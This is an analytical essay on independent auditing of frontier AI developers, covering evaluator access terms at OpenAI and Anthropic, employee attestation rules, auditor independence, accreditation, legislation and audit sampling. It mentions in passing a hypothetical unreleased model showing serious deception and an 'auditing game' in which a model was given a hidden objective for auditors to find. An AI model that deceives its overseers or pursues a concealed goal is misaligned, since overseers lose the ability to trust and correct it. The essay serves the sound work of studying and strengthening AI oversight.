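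OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not because the information is unfavourable. An assessor will often be unable to tell which motive applies, since a damaging document may also contain a trade secret. Researchers at Nightingale, the safety group that criticised the lack of access to Slack, doubt that the arrangement will allow a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

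METR will decide for itself what to look for within the run it examines. It can sample intermediate versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and the monitoring system's output. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

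Transluce's terms have been published in the most detail. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. They may ask for more access, and Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

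The restriction on internal-only models would keep some of the most useful findings from the public. If Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations had missed serious deception in an unreleased model, it could not publish the result. But the committee will receive the unredacted report, which should give directors some of the independent information that an internal audit unit could provide.

### When an employee tells an assessor something

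Apollo may publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is defensible because an employee can misremember or repeat a rumour, and a company may fairly want to check a statement before it appears in print. Financial auditors also look for records that support what staff tell them.

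The rule does the most damage to evidence about supervisors, though. Suppose the colleague in the invented example tells Apollo that she approved the change without reading it. The approval log contains only her name and the date, and nothing else records how much she read. Apollo cannot see the company's Slack, so it probably could not confirm her account. OpenAI would then decide whether the public learned what she said. Information about code is less affected because an assessor can usually find it in the code.

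Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. "They help you find your blind spots," she said. OpenAI also selects the employees, though Apollo can suggest names. An assessor could reduce the harm by publishing how many attestations she requested and how many OpenAI declined, such as six of 30. She could also group the refusals by subject, since six about one training run would be more worrying than six spread across the company.

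### The promises of September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to Amodei's pledge, apart from the three excluded categories. Anthropic's arrangements with other evaluators are much more limited.

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of giving auditors the access an employee has. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied to critics that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being tested. That may be true of the claims OpenAI agreed to have tested, but thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.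 He regards that check as the main job of an embedded evaluator, though he still thinks the projects are worthwhile and the partners credible.

This difference matters more than the number of people or weeks. METR can report on Anthropic's practices as well as its models, so it could in principle examine who approved a training run and what they knew. An assessor at OpenAI would find these facts only while investigating something else. None of the embedded evaluators appears to have published full findings by early December, so it is too early to tell how much of this METR will examine.

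### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also reviews the individuals Transluce sends, to check for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could also use it to keep out a persistent critic.

There is good evidence from another field that how auditors are chosen affects what they report. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that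 a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much the choice of auditor mattered by itself.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to grant it access again. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not yet agreed on its details. A nonprofit whose reputation depends on access may hesitate to write a harsh report, even if nobody threatens it.

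Other business with the client can be a larger temptation. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the United States banned auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to those companies. AI evaluators do not seem to face an equivalent general ban. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Accenture is also in Anthropic's partner network, whose services track ranks firms partly by how many customers they have put on Claude, according to the newsletter *Newsroom Test*. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty's staff may never feel this pressure, but Accenture would have to show that it had kept the two businesses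 separate.

Goodfire raises a similar question. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and was turned down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work. Its tools may well make training safer, and it will publish some of what it learns, but people who help fix a training run are poorly placed to vouch for it afterwards.

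Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

### The right to publish

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles that OpenAI published in September. One of them gives developers time to fix problems before an assessor reveals them. Security researchers have long worked this way, because publishing a flaw before the owner fixes it helps attackers.

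This reason for delaying publication does not apply to a finding about a past decision. If an assessor learns that staff dismissed a real alert in March, nobody can exploit that in April. A delay would mainly give the company time to prepare its reply. The published report should also describe the problem as the assessor first found it, give the date of the fix, and note whether she checked it. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs when the results of their summer pilot came out.

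Redactions can hide the evidence for a conclusion but leave the conclusion in place. Apollo and Transluce may both explain how redactions affected their work, and Transluce will document the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A reader who learns that evidence was redacted can lower her confidence in the conclusion, but she can't check whether the assessor interpreted the redacted evidence correctly, so she still has to trust the assessor's competence.

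### Who tests the auditors?

In 2025, ISACA, a professional body for auditors of computer systems, introduced a general qualification called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates need an existing audit qualification and take a multiple-choice exam on AI governance, operations and audit methods. Someone who passes has probably learned useful vocabulary and procedures, but the exam does not test whether they could find a flawed reward in a training run.

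Brundage and colleagues suggest a more specialised accreditation programme, with several grades and separate endorsements for particular fields. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects financial audits. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The financial board shows why such a body is useful. Of the audits its staff examined in 2023, 46% had serious gaps in their evidence, even though licensed accountants with long careers had signed all of the audits examined. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the board concentrates on riskier ones.

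Developers could test AI auditors directly. Goyal and colleagues cite an "auditing game" in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries failed. Researchers have used such games to study auditing methods, but they would also work as exams for auditors. An accrediting body could prepare ten small training runs, each with a different flaw in the reward, the monitoring or the approval records, and count how many flaws a team found.

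Ten cases would give only a rough result. A team that found nine flaws might, at 95% confidence, have a true success rate as low as 61%. The examiners would also need to include runs without flaws, because otherwise an auditor who reported a flaw in every run would get a perfect score. But even this small test would be better evidence of a team's ability to audit training than a list of its members' former employers.

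### OpenAI's dismissals in October

Auditors also depend on employees feeling free to speak to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The researchers have focused publicly on the terms OpenAI then offered its assessors. All three say that these terms are a retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says that when he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, nobody had a good answer.

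Both accounts could be true, since staff may share information without permission and also be right that the company is too secretive. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate without knowing what was shared. Dismissed staff have a reason to criticise their former employer, and an employer in a dispute over outside scrutiny has a reason to call the matter a breach of confidentiality.

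The effect on other staff is the same whoever was right. An engineer who wants to tell Apollo about a dismissed alert now has to wonder whether OpenAI would treat the conversation as inappropriate sharing. thezvi thinks the firings may discourage such people. California's protection for employees who report dangers may not help, because an embedded assessor is neither a public authority nor part of the company. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing a list of subjects that any employee may discuss with an assessor without asking first, and letting the Safety and Security Committee review any firing that involves an assessor.

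### What laws and the White House accord require

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code must also have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. The code makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluations concern models, so a developer could meet the requirements without an outsider questioning its staff.

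California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. An earlier draft would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this before the bill passed. Developers that use no outside evaluators have to disclose that, and some might hire one to avoid the embarrassment.

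Two other California bills proposed ways to vouch for those who check AI systems and their developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and given certified developers some protection against claims for injury or damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to watch the certifiers closely. The 2025 text of AB 1405 proposed a public register in which AI auditors would have to enrol, with a way for people to report misconduct. A register shows who is practising and makes it possible to exclude someone later, but it does not show whether the auditors on it are competent.

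A legal duty to commission audits can also achieve little if companies decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Researchers who later checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and the researchers could not tell which employers were breaking the law.

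In late November, Goyal and colleagues described federal audit requirements for frontier developers as proposals. The main national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

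ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, which it describes as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord could still be useful if the companies that signed it published comparable accounts of what their auditors saw. Otherwise, a six-week pilot and a multi-year audit with full access could both count as complying with the accord.

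### Can six people audit a laboratory?

METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI each employ thousands, and AI agents produce work far faster than anyone can read it. A sceptic could reasonably say that six auditors will see only what the company shows them.

The Hugging Face investigation lends this objection some support. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers were at first invited for two days and ended up with six. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key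 details. When an audit team relies on AI agents to read the records, those agents become another AI supervisor that someone has to test.

Six people can nonetheless learn a lot from a random sample, because its precision depends on how many cases they examine and hardly at all on how many exist. If an evaluator reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no serious misconduct, she can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all the transcripts contain serious misconduct she would have recognised, whether the company has 10,000 transcripts or ten million. At the pace Bodkin and colleagues planned for their pilot, six people could also complete almost 90 comprehension audits in four months, enough to reveal even a fairly low rate of failure.

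For this to work, the evaluators must draw the sample themselves from a complete list. If the company leaves a training run off the list, by mistake or on purpose, no sample will include it. Auditors could look for missing runs by comparing the computing time used by the listed runs with the company's total. If the listed runs account for only 92% of the total, someone has to explain the other 8%. Brundage and colleagues expect full accounting of this kind only at AAL-3.

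Even with a complete list of decisions, an auditor who checks a random sample would probably miss a single concealed one. To find it, she depends on staff to tell her where to look, so restrictions on interviews hinder a small audit team more than a large one.

One person could answer many of the questions about supervisors. An evaluator who spent 20 minutes on each of the last 300 serious alerts, reading what the on-call staff saw and what they decided, would finish in about two and a half weeks. She could then ask the staff to explain the decisions that looked wrong. The agreements at OpenAI do not assign this review to anyone, and sending more people would not change that.
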